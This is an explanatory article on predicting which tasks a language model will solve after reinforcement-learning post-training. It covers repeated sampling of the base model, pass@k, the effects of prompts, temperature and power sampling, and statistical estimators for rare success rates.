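# Predicting which tasks a trained language model will solve from repeated sampling of its base model

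## What is predicted, and from what

A language model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so its answers to the same question can vary. In repeated sampling, researchers give the model a question many times, for example a thousand, and a few answers may be right even when nearly all are wrong. Some are now asking whether the frequency of these rare correct answers, before any further training, predicts which tasks the model or its successors will later solve. Most direct tests date from 2025 and 2026, use small open models on mathematics problems, and have appeared as preprints.

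A model might get every problem wrong on two tasks of 100 problems each when it attempts each problem once. If a researcher then samples 100 answers to each problem, 40 of the 10,000 answers might be correct on the first task and none on the second. The model's success rate is then about 0.4% on the first task, while its rate on the second is too low for 10,000 samples to detect and may be zero. The hypothesis is that further training is more likely to enable the model to solve the first task than the second.

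### The terms

The *base model* is the model before the training whose effect we want to predict. Usually it has only gone through pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to continue text from a large corpus. But a model that has had further training can also serve as the base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compares one base model of each kind. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a pre-trained model specialised in mathematics, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned from a stronger model's long written-out reasoning.

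*Post-training* covers everything after pre-training, such as supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning. Most studies of the same-model forecast use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the model generates a response and a *verifier*, an automatic check, assigns a reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests. Common algorithms draw several responses to the same prompt and adjust the model according to their relative rewards. The training needs no worked solutions and uses only what the model already produces, which is the main reason to think a rare correct answer might matter.

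A *problem* is one question, and a *task* is a set of problems that test one ability, such as three-digit addition. The *pass rate* p of a problem is the probability that one sampled answer is correct under a fixed sampling method. The *chance level* is the score that guessing earns, which is 25% on four-option multiple choice and close to zero, though not always zero, where the answer can be any number. For example, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that always giving the most common answer in the training set would score 2.6% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

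*Emergence* is a rise in the score on a task from chance level to reliably above it. The usual definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The term also applies when the same model rises above chance after more training. Three-digit addition is the standard example. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

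Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. Some attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring, because some of the jumps become gradual when partial credit is given. Berti and colleagues mostly disagree and list jumps that remain under smoother measures. Wei and colleagues found that on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a suite of over 200 benchmarks, the probability that models gave to the correct answer improved with size while their accuracy was still near random. A forecaster can use this finding without settling the dispute. Wei and colleagues could not use the improvement to predict when accuracy would rise, and repeated sampling is another attempt to measure improvement that accuracy does not yet show.

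### From pass rate to pass@k

For a single problem, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

since one sample fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. A problem with p = 0.004 has a pass@1 of 0.4%, a pass@100 of 33% and a pass@1,000 of 98%. For a task, pass@k is the average over its problems, and then it matters how the successes lie. If the 40 correct answers in the invented example come from 100 problems that each have a pass rate of 0.4%, the task's pass@100 is 33%. If all 40 come from two problems with a pass rate of 20% each, it is about 2%. The average pass rate is the same in both cases.

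The measure comes from code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took it over from Kulal and colleagues (2019) to evaluate Codex, a GPT model that they had fine-tuned on public code. They wrote 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and the tests served as verifier. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample; with 100 samples it produced at least one correct program for 70.2%. Three of the problems that the paper prints have pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, a hundred samples would solve the last of these about 39% of the time. (Estimating pass@k from a finite number of samples takes more care than plugging a measured rate into the formula.)

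Chen and colleagues counted this way because programmers also try several versions and keep the one that passes the tests. They were not forecasting, but they later fine-tuned Codex on correct standalone functions, and the single-sample score rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. These totals don't show whether the gain came from problems that Codex had already solved occasionally before fine-tuning, which a forecaster would want to know.

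The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of what the model can solve given k attempts. It warns that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. The predictor and the outcome in a forecast therefore usually use different values of k. The forecaster uses the tasks the base model solves at least once in many attempts to predict which tasks the trained model will solve on its first attempt.

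### Two forecasts with one name

The question of which tasks a model will solve later can refer to the same model after post-training, or to another model that is larger or trained for longer. Duan studies the first case, asking whether anyone can tell, before post-training starts, which problems a given base model will improve on. Snell and colleagues formalized the second as *emergence prediction*, which means using only models that score at chance on a task to predict the point in scaling at which later models will rise above it. They point out that extrapolating a task's curve works well once it has left chance level, but they knew of no existing method for making predictions before then. Their own method fine-tunes small models and does not count rare successes, so forecasts from repeated sampling address the same question using different evidence.

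The forecasts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and for larger models need separate evidence, because a rare correct answer plays a different role in each. In RLVR, the verifier rewards the correct answer, and the update makes similar answers more frequent. A larger model that starts from scratch is not trained on the smaller model's answers, so the smaller model's occasional success can only be a sign that the shared data and training method are starting to produce the ability. A later checkpoint of the same pre-training run (a saved copy of the model partway through) is an intermediate case. It inherits the earlier weights, but ordinary pre-training doesn't reward the answers that the earlier checkpoint happened to get right.

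The unit of prediction also tends to differ. Studies of post-training can follow individual problems because they sample the same model before and after training, while work on scale has mostly predicted performance on whole benchmarks.

### Final accuracy and gain

Suppose training raises the pass rate on one problem from 60% to 80% and on another from 0.4% to 50%. A predictor that ranks problems by their starting pass rate would put the first problem higher, which is correct if the target is final accuracy. It would be wrong if the target is *gain*, the pass rate after training minus the pass rate before it, because the first problem gains 20 percentage points and the second gains 49.6.

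Final accuracy is easier to predict than gain, the improvement over the base model, because it partly reflects what the model could already do before training. Duan finds that signals available before training account for roughly twice as much of the predictable variation in final accuracy as in gain, even among problems that the base model solved in fewer than a tenth of its samples. Limiting the pool to tasks with near-zero initial accuracy narrows this difference but does not remove it.

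Published claims sometimes treat evidence about a model's final performance as evidence about its improvement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares the pass@k of a base model with its pass@k after reinforcement learning, finds that the two generally rise together, and suggests using the base figure as a low-compute guide to whether such training will yield gains. But if training added the same amount to every model, models that started higher would still end higher. The comparison therefore supports forecasts of a model's final pass@k, but forecasting its improvement requires comparing base pass@k with the gain from training.

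### Scoring a forecast

A fair test starts with tasks on which the model currently scores at chance. The forecaster decides in advance what will count as emergence and which rule will predict it, such as "flag a task if at least 5 of 10,000 samples are correct". Then someone trains the model, or waits for a larger one, and counts how many of the flagged and unflagged tasks emerged.

In an invented case the pool holds 40 tasks, the rule flags 12 of them, and 10 of the 40 later emerge:

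| | Emerged | Stayed at chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (hits) | 4 (false alarms) | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 (misses) | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged tasks that emerged, 8 of 12, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of emerging tasks that the rule flagged, 8 of 10, or 80%. Both need to be compared with the *base rate*, the share of all tasks in the pool that emerged, which is 25%. Picking 12 tasks at random would give three hits on average. Overall accuracy is a poor summary because the rule is right on 34 of 40 tasks, or 85%, but predicting that no task will emerge would be right on 75%. The small counts also make these estimates uncertain. With 12 flagged tasks, a precision of 67% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 35% to 90%.

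A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Flagging all 40 tasks gives perfect recall, but precision drops to the base rate. Requiring 30 correct samples may eliminate both the false alarms and half the hits.

The pool must also contain tasks that could fail to emerge. Snell and colleagues validated their method on four benchmarks where larger open models had already risen above chance, so their test can measure errors in timing but not false alarms, where a task predicted to emerge never does. Studies of single problems often compute a rank correlation between the pass rate and the later gain instead of using flags. This uses more of the data but gives less information about how a yes-or-no decision would have turned out.

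Repeated sampling should be compared with other predictors, most obviously the single-attempt score, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation. On any one problem, both measure the same quantity, because pass@1 is p, and extra samples only make the estimate more precise. On a benchmark with thousands of problems, one attempt at each already gives a decent estimate of the average. Repeated sampling is therefore worth the extra computation only if it helps where single-attempt scores can't separate tasks, either because the tasks all score zero or because they have equal averages but different spreads over the problems. Other predictors include the pass rate of a larger model and the results of a model already trained from the same base. If any of these predictors ranks the tasks as well as repeated sampling does, the ten thousand samples are unnecessary.

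The single-attempt score leaves room for a better predictor. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with public training checkpoints, that both had 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic. They gave both the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. One checkpoint reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. The typical difference may be smaller, since these are the highest scores from several runs. The result shows that the current score misses something about how a model responds to training, but it doesn't show that the model's rare successes would have revealed it.

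### Who would use it

Developers already act on forecasts of this kind, often without testing them. Duan describes training pipelines that discard every problem whose sampled answers are all wrong, and curricula that order problems by the model's current pass rate. Choosing a starting checkpoint or pre-training data involves a similar forecast, but about whole models rather than single problems. Snell and colleagues suggest comparing two corpora by using small models to predict which would lead to earlier emergence. *PertMind* (2026) provides an example from biology. Before reinforcement learning, its developers sampled up to 50 answers per query from a 4-billion-parameter model on a task about the effects of disturbing a cell, and compared the results with the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. They took the correct answers as grounds for going ahead. But with three possible answers,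 repeated guessing also soon finds the right one, so a check like this must correct for luck before it can provide strong evidence.

Evaluators worry instead that a model that fails a test for some dangerous ability today may pass after a few weeks of further training, whether by its developer or by anyone else who has the weights. Snell and colleagues include policymakers among those who need warning, and give deception, biological risk and malicious software as examples. For these users, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, so a low threshold makes sense. A developer with a fixed training budget may prefer a high one.

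Mao and colleagues call the quantity the evaluator wants to know *reachability*. For a given score J on the task, training budget B and set of permitted training procedures, a model's reachability is the highest expected J that any of those procedures can attain from that model within B. The difference between reachability and the model's current J is the room for improvement. Nobody can compute reachability by trying every procedure, so a low-compute measurement on the model before this training would be useful if it tracked reachability. Under this definition, a question such as "could this model learn to do it?" has no single answer until someone specifies the training, the data and the budget.

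## How the answers are sampled

A task's pass rate depends on both the model and the *sampler*, which includes the prompt, the temperature, any cut-off for unlikely words, the length limit and the program that extracts the final answer. A sampler setting that halves every pass rate does little harm to a forecast, because the tasks stay in the same order. Settings that lower some rates much more than others are harmful because they can reorder the tasks.

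### The prompt

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave two pre-trained mathematics models the same benchmarks under four prompts. One prompt was the bare question, and another put four worked examples before it. The other two were templates: Qwen's own chat format, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the format of DeepSeek-R1, which describes a conversation with an assistant that thinks before it answers. The models always wrote the likeliest next *token* (a word or piece of a word) and stopped after 3,000 tokens. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had these scores, in percent:

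| Prompt | MATH500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 61.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 20.0 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 32.5 | 22.8 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 0.0 |

The prompt changes the order of the benchmarks as well as the scores. OlympiadBench looks easier than Minerva Math under three prompts and harder under the R1 template. The AIME 2024 score goes from above Minerva Math's to zero, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of five or six correct answers. MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, has the highest score under every prompt. The larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 69.0% of MATH500 from the bare question and 0.0% with the R1 template, so a forecaster who tried only that template would have concluded that the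 model could not do competition mathematics.

Base models are this sensitive because they continue text, and an answer is only one way to continue a question. A base model may instead add more questions, or it may solve the problem and then start another. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether responses were attempts at an answer. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with the R1 template, while Qwen2.5 models answered every question without any template, so any single prompt will favor some models over others. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training data contained questions joined to their answers. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also reports large template effects on a bigger base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

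Worked examples show the model what an answer should look like, though they may also hint at a method. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* gave the base checkpoints eight because the checkpoints could not reliably follow instructions to answer a question, and eight examples gave the highest accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the models answered without examples. The comparison therefore changes both the prompt and the model, and the gain would have looked larger if the base model had also answered without examples.

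### Temperature and truncation

*Temperature* controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest token. At each step the model gives every possible token i a score z_i, and the sampler draws token i with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Problem A needs the first token at ten such steps in a row. Problem B needs the third token at one such step, and the rest of its solution is certain.

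| T | First token | Second token | Third token | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 24% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 0.1% | 18.6% |

A is the easier problem at T = 0.5 but the harder one at T = 1. A low temperature raises the success rate on problems with long solutions made up of likely steps, and lowers it on problems whose solution requires an unlikely step.

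Temperature matters more for base models than for post-trained models. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B solved 39.0% of MATH500 with plain sampling and 63.1% at temperature 0.25. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the scores were 73.1% and 75.4%. A base model probably puts more weight on odd continuations, and the resulting errors accumulate over several hundred tokens.

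Average accuracy can also stay flat while the set of solved problems changes. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, 2025) drew 1,024 answers per question from post-trained Qwen3 models at each of twelve temperatures. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy barely changed with temperature. But it solved 18 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (60.0%) at least once at temperature 0.6, and 22 (73.3%) across all twelve temperatures combined. The combined set had about twelve times as many samples.

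Some of this is luck. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. If the success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would fail about 13% of the time. Their comparison using similar numbers of samples is more convincing evidence that varying the temperature helps. Drawing 13,312 samples at temperature 0.7 alone yielded valid solutions to no additional problems, while spreading a similar number across the temperatures yielded valid solutions to two more.

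*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) collected more detailed data, typically 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. It tested four models on code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about what people believe. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak as temperature varied. The paper defines a question's efficient range as the temperatures at which its success rate is at least half the peak. Harder questions had narrower ranges that overlapped less, but the overlap shrank only with the logarithm of difficulty.

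By this definition, a rate measured inside a question's efficient range is at least half the question's best rate. Sampling at one temperature therefore preserves the order of two questions whose best rates differ tenfold, provided that the temperature lies in both ranges. It may reverse the order of questions with similar best rates, or greatly underestimate the best rate of a question whose range doesn't include that temperature. All four models had been post-trained, so the ranges may lie at different temperatures for base models.

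The best temperature for a whole task can also depend on k. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) points out that pass@k on a single problem always rises with p, so the temperature that maximises p is best for every k. When pass@k is averaged over many problems, the best temperature rises with k if warmer sampling helps the harder problems proportionally more. For one Codex model, the best temperature was about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A temperature tuned for single attempts may therefore be a poor choice for finding rare successes.

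*Top-p truncation* keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and discards the rest. In the example above at T = 1, the first two tokens reach 91%, so the third is discarded. The pass rate on A rises from 1.7% to 4.4%, but the rate on B falls from 9.0% to zero, and no number of samples would show that the model could solve it. Forecasters looking for rare successes have good reason to turn truncation off, as Talwar and colleagues did to keep the model's distribution unaltered.

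### Length limit, answer extraction and number of attempts

Answers that reach the length limit before they are finished count as wrong. This lowers the pass rate most on problems with long solutions, so it can change how problems rank by pass rate. Talwar and colleagues set the limit at 1,564 tokens, while Wu and colleagues allowed up to 96,000 in one experiment. The limit lowers base models' scores more because they may repeat themselves or drift off topic until they reach it. Later training can raise scores partly by teaching models to finish their answers.

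The verifier must also find the final answer in the text. Many mathematics prompts ask the model to box its answer with a typesetting command that the verifier can search for, and the verifier may reject a correct answer outside the box. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) tracked the number of boxed answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during reinforcement learning. Test accuracy closely followed that number as it rose, so better formatting accounts for much of the improvement. On MATH500 and two other benchmarks, accuracy kept rising after most answers were boxed, which may reflect better reasoning.

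Answer extraction can change the order of tasks if the model uses the expected format on some tasks but not on others. A simple check is to count the responses that contain a readable answer. If 10% of the responses to a task do, and 4% of all responses are correct, the model is right 40% of the time when it uses the expected format. Another task with the same 4% might have a readable answer in every response. Failures would then be mostly due to format on the first task and to ability on the second.

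The number of attempts determines how small a value of p can be detected, but it doesn't change p itself. With ten attempts per problem, most hard problems are tied at zero successes, so some methods, such as PassUntil, keep sampling until successes appear. The choice of k can change the ranking of tasks, but not of individual problems, because a task's pass@k depends on how its successes are spread across its problems.

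### Power sampling

Temperature and truncation act on one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced a sampler that favours whole answers that the base model considers likely. They started from the suspicion that reinforcement learning mostly *sharpens* a model, making its likely answers likelier. If so, sampling from a sharper version of the base model should give similar scores without training. They chose as their target the *power distribution*,

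π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ_x′ p(x′)^α

where p(x) is the base model's probability of the complete answer x, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Sampling at temperature 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it rescales them at every token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the resulting probability of a complete answer as

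r(x) = p(x)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Z_t is the sum of the next-token probabilities at step t, each raised to the power α. Z_t equals 1 when the model is certain of the next token and is smaller when several tokens compete. Dividing by a small Z_t favours answers that pass through uncertain steps, and the power distribution has no such bias.

Karan and Du illustrate this with two-token answers. The answer ab has probability 0.40, while ba and bb have 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.9, but rescaling them would not affect the comparison.) With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each first token, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 0.50² = 0.25 for b, so b is more likely to be chosen. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete answer before adding them up, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for b, so a, the first token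 of the most likely answer, is more likely to be chosen.

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
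3. The sampler replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]), where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. Otherwise it keeps x.
4. After ten such rewrites the model adds the next block, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The procedure uses no verifier or training. With unlimited rewrites, its output would follow the power distribution exactly. With N rewrites per block of B tokens and answers of L tokens, it generates about NL/(4B) times as many tokens as plain sampling. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, this ratio is 8.84, so 10,000 power samples require generating about as many tokens as 88,000 plain ones.

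Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO, the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which they ran on the MATH training problems. They tested on MATH500, on HumanEval (the 164 Python problems written to evaluate Codex) and on GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The scores are percentages for one final answer per problem, with α = 4:

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
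|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
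| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For both Qwen models, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on MATH500 and beats it on HumanEval. Low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains from power sampling on MATH500. For Phi-3.5, an instruction-tuned model, power sampling beats GRPO by a wide margin on HumanEval, partly because GRPO made that model worse. The two Qwen models have identical plain-sampling scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error.

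Several variants change how the sampler searches. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with an approximation that takes less computation, and *PreSTO* (2026) speeds up the original procedure. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the rewriting and considers several candidates at a time. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), one chain of rewrites explores with a low α while another uses a high α, and the sampler occasionally proposes swapping their texts. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model to imitate the power distribution, which moves computation from sampling to training.

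Talwar and colleagues argue that the practical samplers never reach the power distribution. At high α, the Metropolis-Hastings version accepts a rewrite almost only when it is more likely than the old text, so it acts as a search for increasingly likely text. They also tried a simpler sampler that has the model write 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most likely. On Qwen2.5-7B, this solved 70.0% of MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC, a 2026 variant that also develops many answers in parallel. The comparison did not include the original sampler. When they fine-tuned the base model to match the power distribution closely, its answers became uselessly short, because each additional token lowers an answer's total probability. The scores in the table are therefore better evidence for searching for likely answers than for the power distribution itself.

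*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows that the same α can also affect two problems very differently. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as its rival becomes 16 times as likely, but one that was 100 times as likely becomes 100 million times as likely, and the rival is almost never sampled. Ranking problems by their rates under power sampling would therefore reflect both the model's ability and how much sharpening each problem received.

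### Which sampler suits forecasting

One option is to sample and score answers with the same prompt, temperature, length limit and verifier that training will use. The measured rate is then the probability that a sampled answer earns a reward at the start of training. Published predictors do not always match these settings. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, for instance, used worked examples only for the base model.

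A matched rate can still give too low a prediction when the prompt suits the base model poorly. Liu and colleagues report that a mismatched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability and that reinforcement learning can then rebuild it. Measuring again with worked examples in the prompt helps identify such cases, because a problem the model solves only with examples may just need a change of format.

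The other option is to imitate the trained model, for instance with power sampling. This may give a good estimate of final average accuracy, but it is badly suited to rare successes. Suppose a problem has one correct answer with probability 10% and one wrong answer with probability 90%. Power sampling with α = 4 lowers the correct answer's probability to about 0.015%, whereas reinforcement learning would raise it by rewarding that answer. The effect varies on real problems because they have many possible solutions, but Yang and colleagues observed a related pattern in which sharpening raised the total probability of correct answers but raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer even more. Milder sharpening may do less damage. Talwar and colleagues found that α = 1.5 increased pass@k at large k, though they showed this for only one instruction-tuned model on MATH500.

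Two methods with similar averages may also solve different problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling solved 374 of the 500 problems in MATH500 and GRPO solved about 392, so the number solved by both could be anywhere from about 266 to 374. Karan and Du do not report the overlap, and there seems to be no published problem-by-problem comparison of power sampling with a trained model.

Wu and colleagues sampled Qwen3-4B at many temperatures on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and compared it with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of the same model after further reinforcement learning. Each model left three problems unsolved, two of them shared, so the same 26 problems were solved by both. But both models had many attempts at each problem, so the result does not show which problems the trained model would solve on its first attempt.

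## Estimating small success rates

With a fixed sampler, each problem has a definite pass rate p, which the forecaster must estimate from c correct answers in n samples. When p is small, c is usually 0, 1 or 2, so the estimate depends heavily on chance. It also depends on the formula used to calculate it, and some commonly used formulas are wrong by a factor of two or more.

### From a count to pass@k

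The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers and check whether any of them is correct. This gives only a yes or a no for each problem, so the result can change a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues drew more samples than k (200 for values of k up to 100) and used the estimator

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only wrong answers. The estimate is therefore the probability that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one success, which is also how *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines it.

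Suppose 3 of 256 samples are correct and k is 32. The two binomial coefficients are enormous, but most of their factors cancel:

1 − (224/256) × (223/255) × (222/254) ≈ 0.33

The first factor is the probability that the first correct answer is not among the 32 picked. The other two are the corresponding probabilities for the second and third correct answers, given that the earlier ones were left out.

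This estimator is *unbiased*, which means the estimates would average out to the true pass@k if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. This holds because any k of the n samples are k independent attempts.

Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.31 in the same example and is too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. For example, if p is 1/2, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Two samples contain no success a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. For these counts, substitution gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625, while the unbiased estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. The error can be large when successes are rare. With p = 1% and 100 samples, the true pass@100 is 63%, but substitution gives 47%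 on average.

An unbiased estimate of pass@k can still be very noisy, especially when k is close to n. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) derives a variance of p(1 − p)/n for k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) for k = n. With p = 1% and n = 100, the standard deviation is one percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100, because the pass@100 estimate can only be 0 or 1. *QuestA* (2025) reduces the noise by drawing at least 2k samples.

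For ranking single problems, the pass@k estimate is no better than the raw success count, and it can add ties because it equals 1 for every count above n − k. The success rate inferred from the count is also uncertain. For 3 successes in 256 samples, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard exact interval for a proportion, is about 0.24% to 3.4%, which corresponds to a pass@32 of 7% to 67%.

### When no sample is correct

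The usual error formula, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) with p̂ = c/n, gives an error of zero when c is zero, as if the problem were certainly impossible. A better approach is to ask how large p could be without making n failures in a row surprising. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n for large n.

| Samples, all wrong | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of this result if p is 1% |
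|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 85% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | practically zero |

"Never solved" always means "not solved within this budget". Of 100 problems that each have a pass rate of 1%, about 53 would appear unsolvable after 64 samples each, and about 8 after 256. If the trained model later solves these problems, training has not necessarily created a new ability. Labels based on 8 or 16 samples are even less stable.

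The same bound applies to a task's average pass rate. If 100 samples on each of 100 problems contain no success, the average is probably below 0.03%, though any single problem could still have a pass rate of almost 3%.

Bayesian methods avoid an estimate of exactly zero by starting from a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for p, and updating it with the count. If the prior treats every value of p as equally plausible, the mean of the updated distribution is (c + 1)/(n + 2), or 1.5% after 64 failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the updated distribution for one question also gives error bars for its pass@k. When successes are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Treating p = 50% as just as plausible as p = 0.1% is too optimistic for a task on which the model scores at chance.

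### Sampling until a success

A fixed number of samples is wasteful on easy problems and often too small for hard ones. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which fixes the number of successes instead. The evaluator draws and checks answers one at a time until r have passed, then scores the problem as r/K, where K is the total number of attempts. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and capped attempts per problem at 10,000 on HumanEval and 100,000 on tasks from BIG-Bench.

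In principle, this method can measure any rate above zero, since the evaluator can always draw more samples. In a pilot with four small open models and up to 10,000 samples per question, most questions in two BIG-Bench tasks received at least one correct answer. Hu and colleagues detected success rates of around 1 in 100,000 with their own models of 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and used such measurements to forecast the scores of larger models. On three of eight tasks about unusual patterns in the prompt, one or both of the two smallest models still had no success within 100,000 attempts per question. The method also assumes that guessing earns a score of zero, so multiple-choice questions need a correction first.

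Sampling until a problem has been solved r times takes r/p attempts on average, where p is the model's success rate per attempt. With r = 2, a problem with p = 10% takes about 20 attempts and one with p = 0.01% takes about 20,000. Nearly all the computation therefore goes to the hardest problems, and a problem with p = 0 reaches the limit on attempts.

Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the *maximum likelihood estimate*, which is the value of p that makes the observed K most probable. They do not discuss its bias, which is severe for small r. With r = 1, the first success comes on attempt K with probability p(1 − p)^(K−1), so the average score is

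E[1/K] = Σ (1/K) p(1 − p)^(K−1) = [p/(1 − p)] Σ (1 − p)^K / K = p ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

where K runs from 1 upwards and the last step uses the series Σ x^K/K = −ln(1 − x). For p = 0.01 this gives 0.01 × 4.605/0.99, or about 0.047, nearly five times the true rate. Lucky early successes cause the inflation. One time in a hundred, the first attempt succeeds and the problem receives a score of 1, and this case alone contributes 0.01 to the average.

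A simple correction for r ≥ 2 is to use (r − 1)/(K − 1). The probability that the r-th success comes on attempt K is C(K − 1, r − 1) p^r (1 − p)^(K−r). Multiplying by (r − 1)/(K − 1) turns the coefficient into C(K − 2, r − 2). The result is p times the probability that the (r − 1)-th success comes on attempt K − 1. These probabilities sum to 1 over all K, so the average estimate is exactly p. If the evaluator reaches the cap before the r-th success, dividing successes by attempts keeps the estimate unbiased.

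| True pass rate | Average of 1/K, r = 1 | Average of 2/K, r = 2 | Average of 1/(K − 1), r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 0.20% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.092% | 0.020% | 0.01% |

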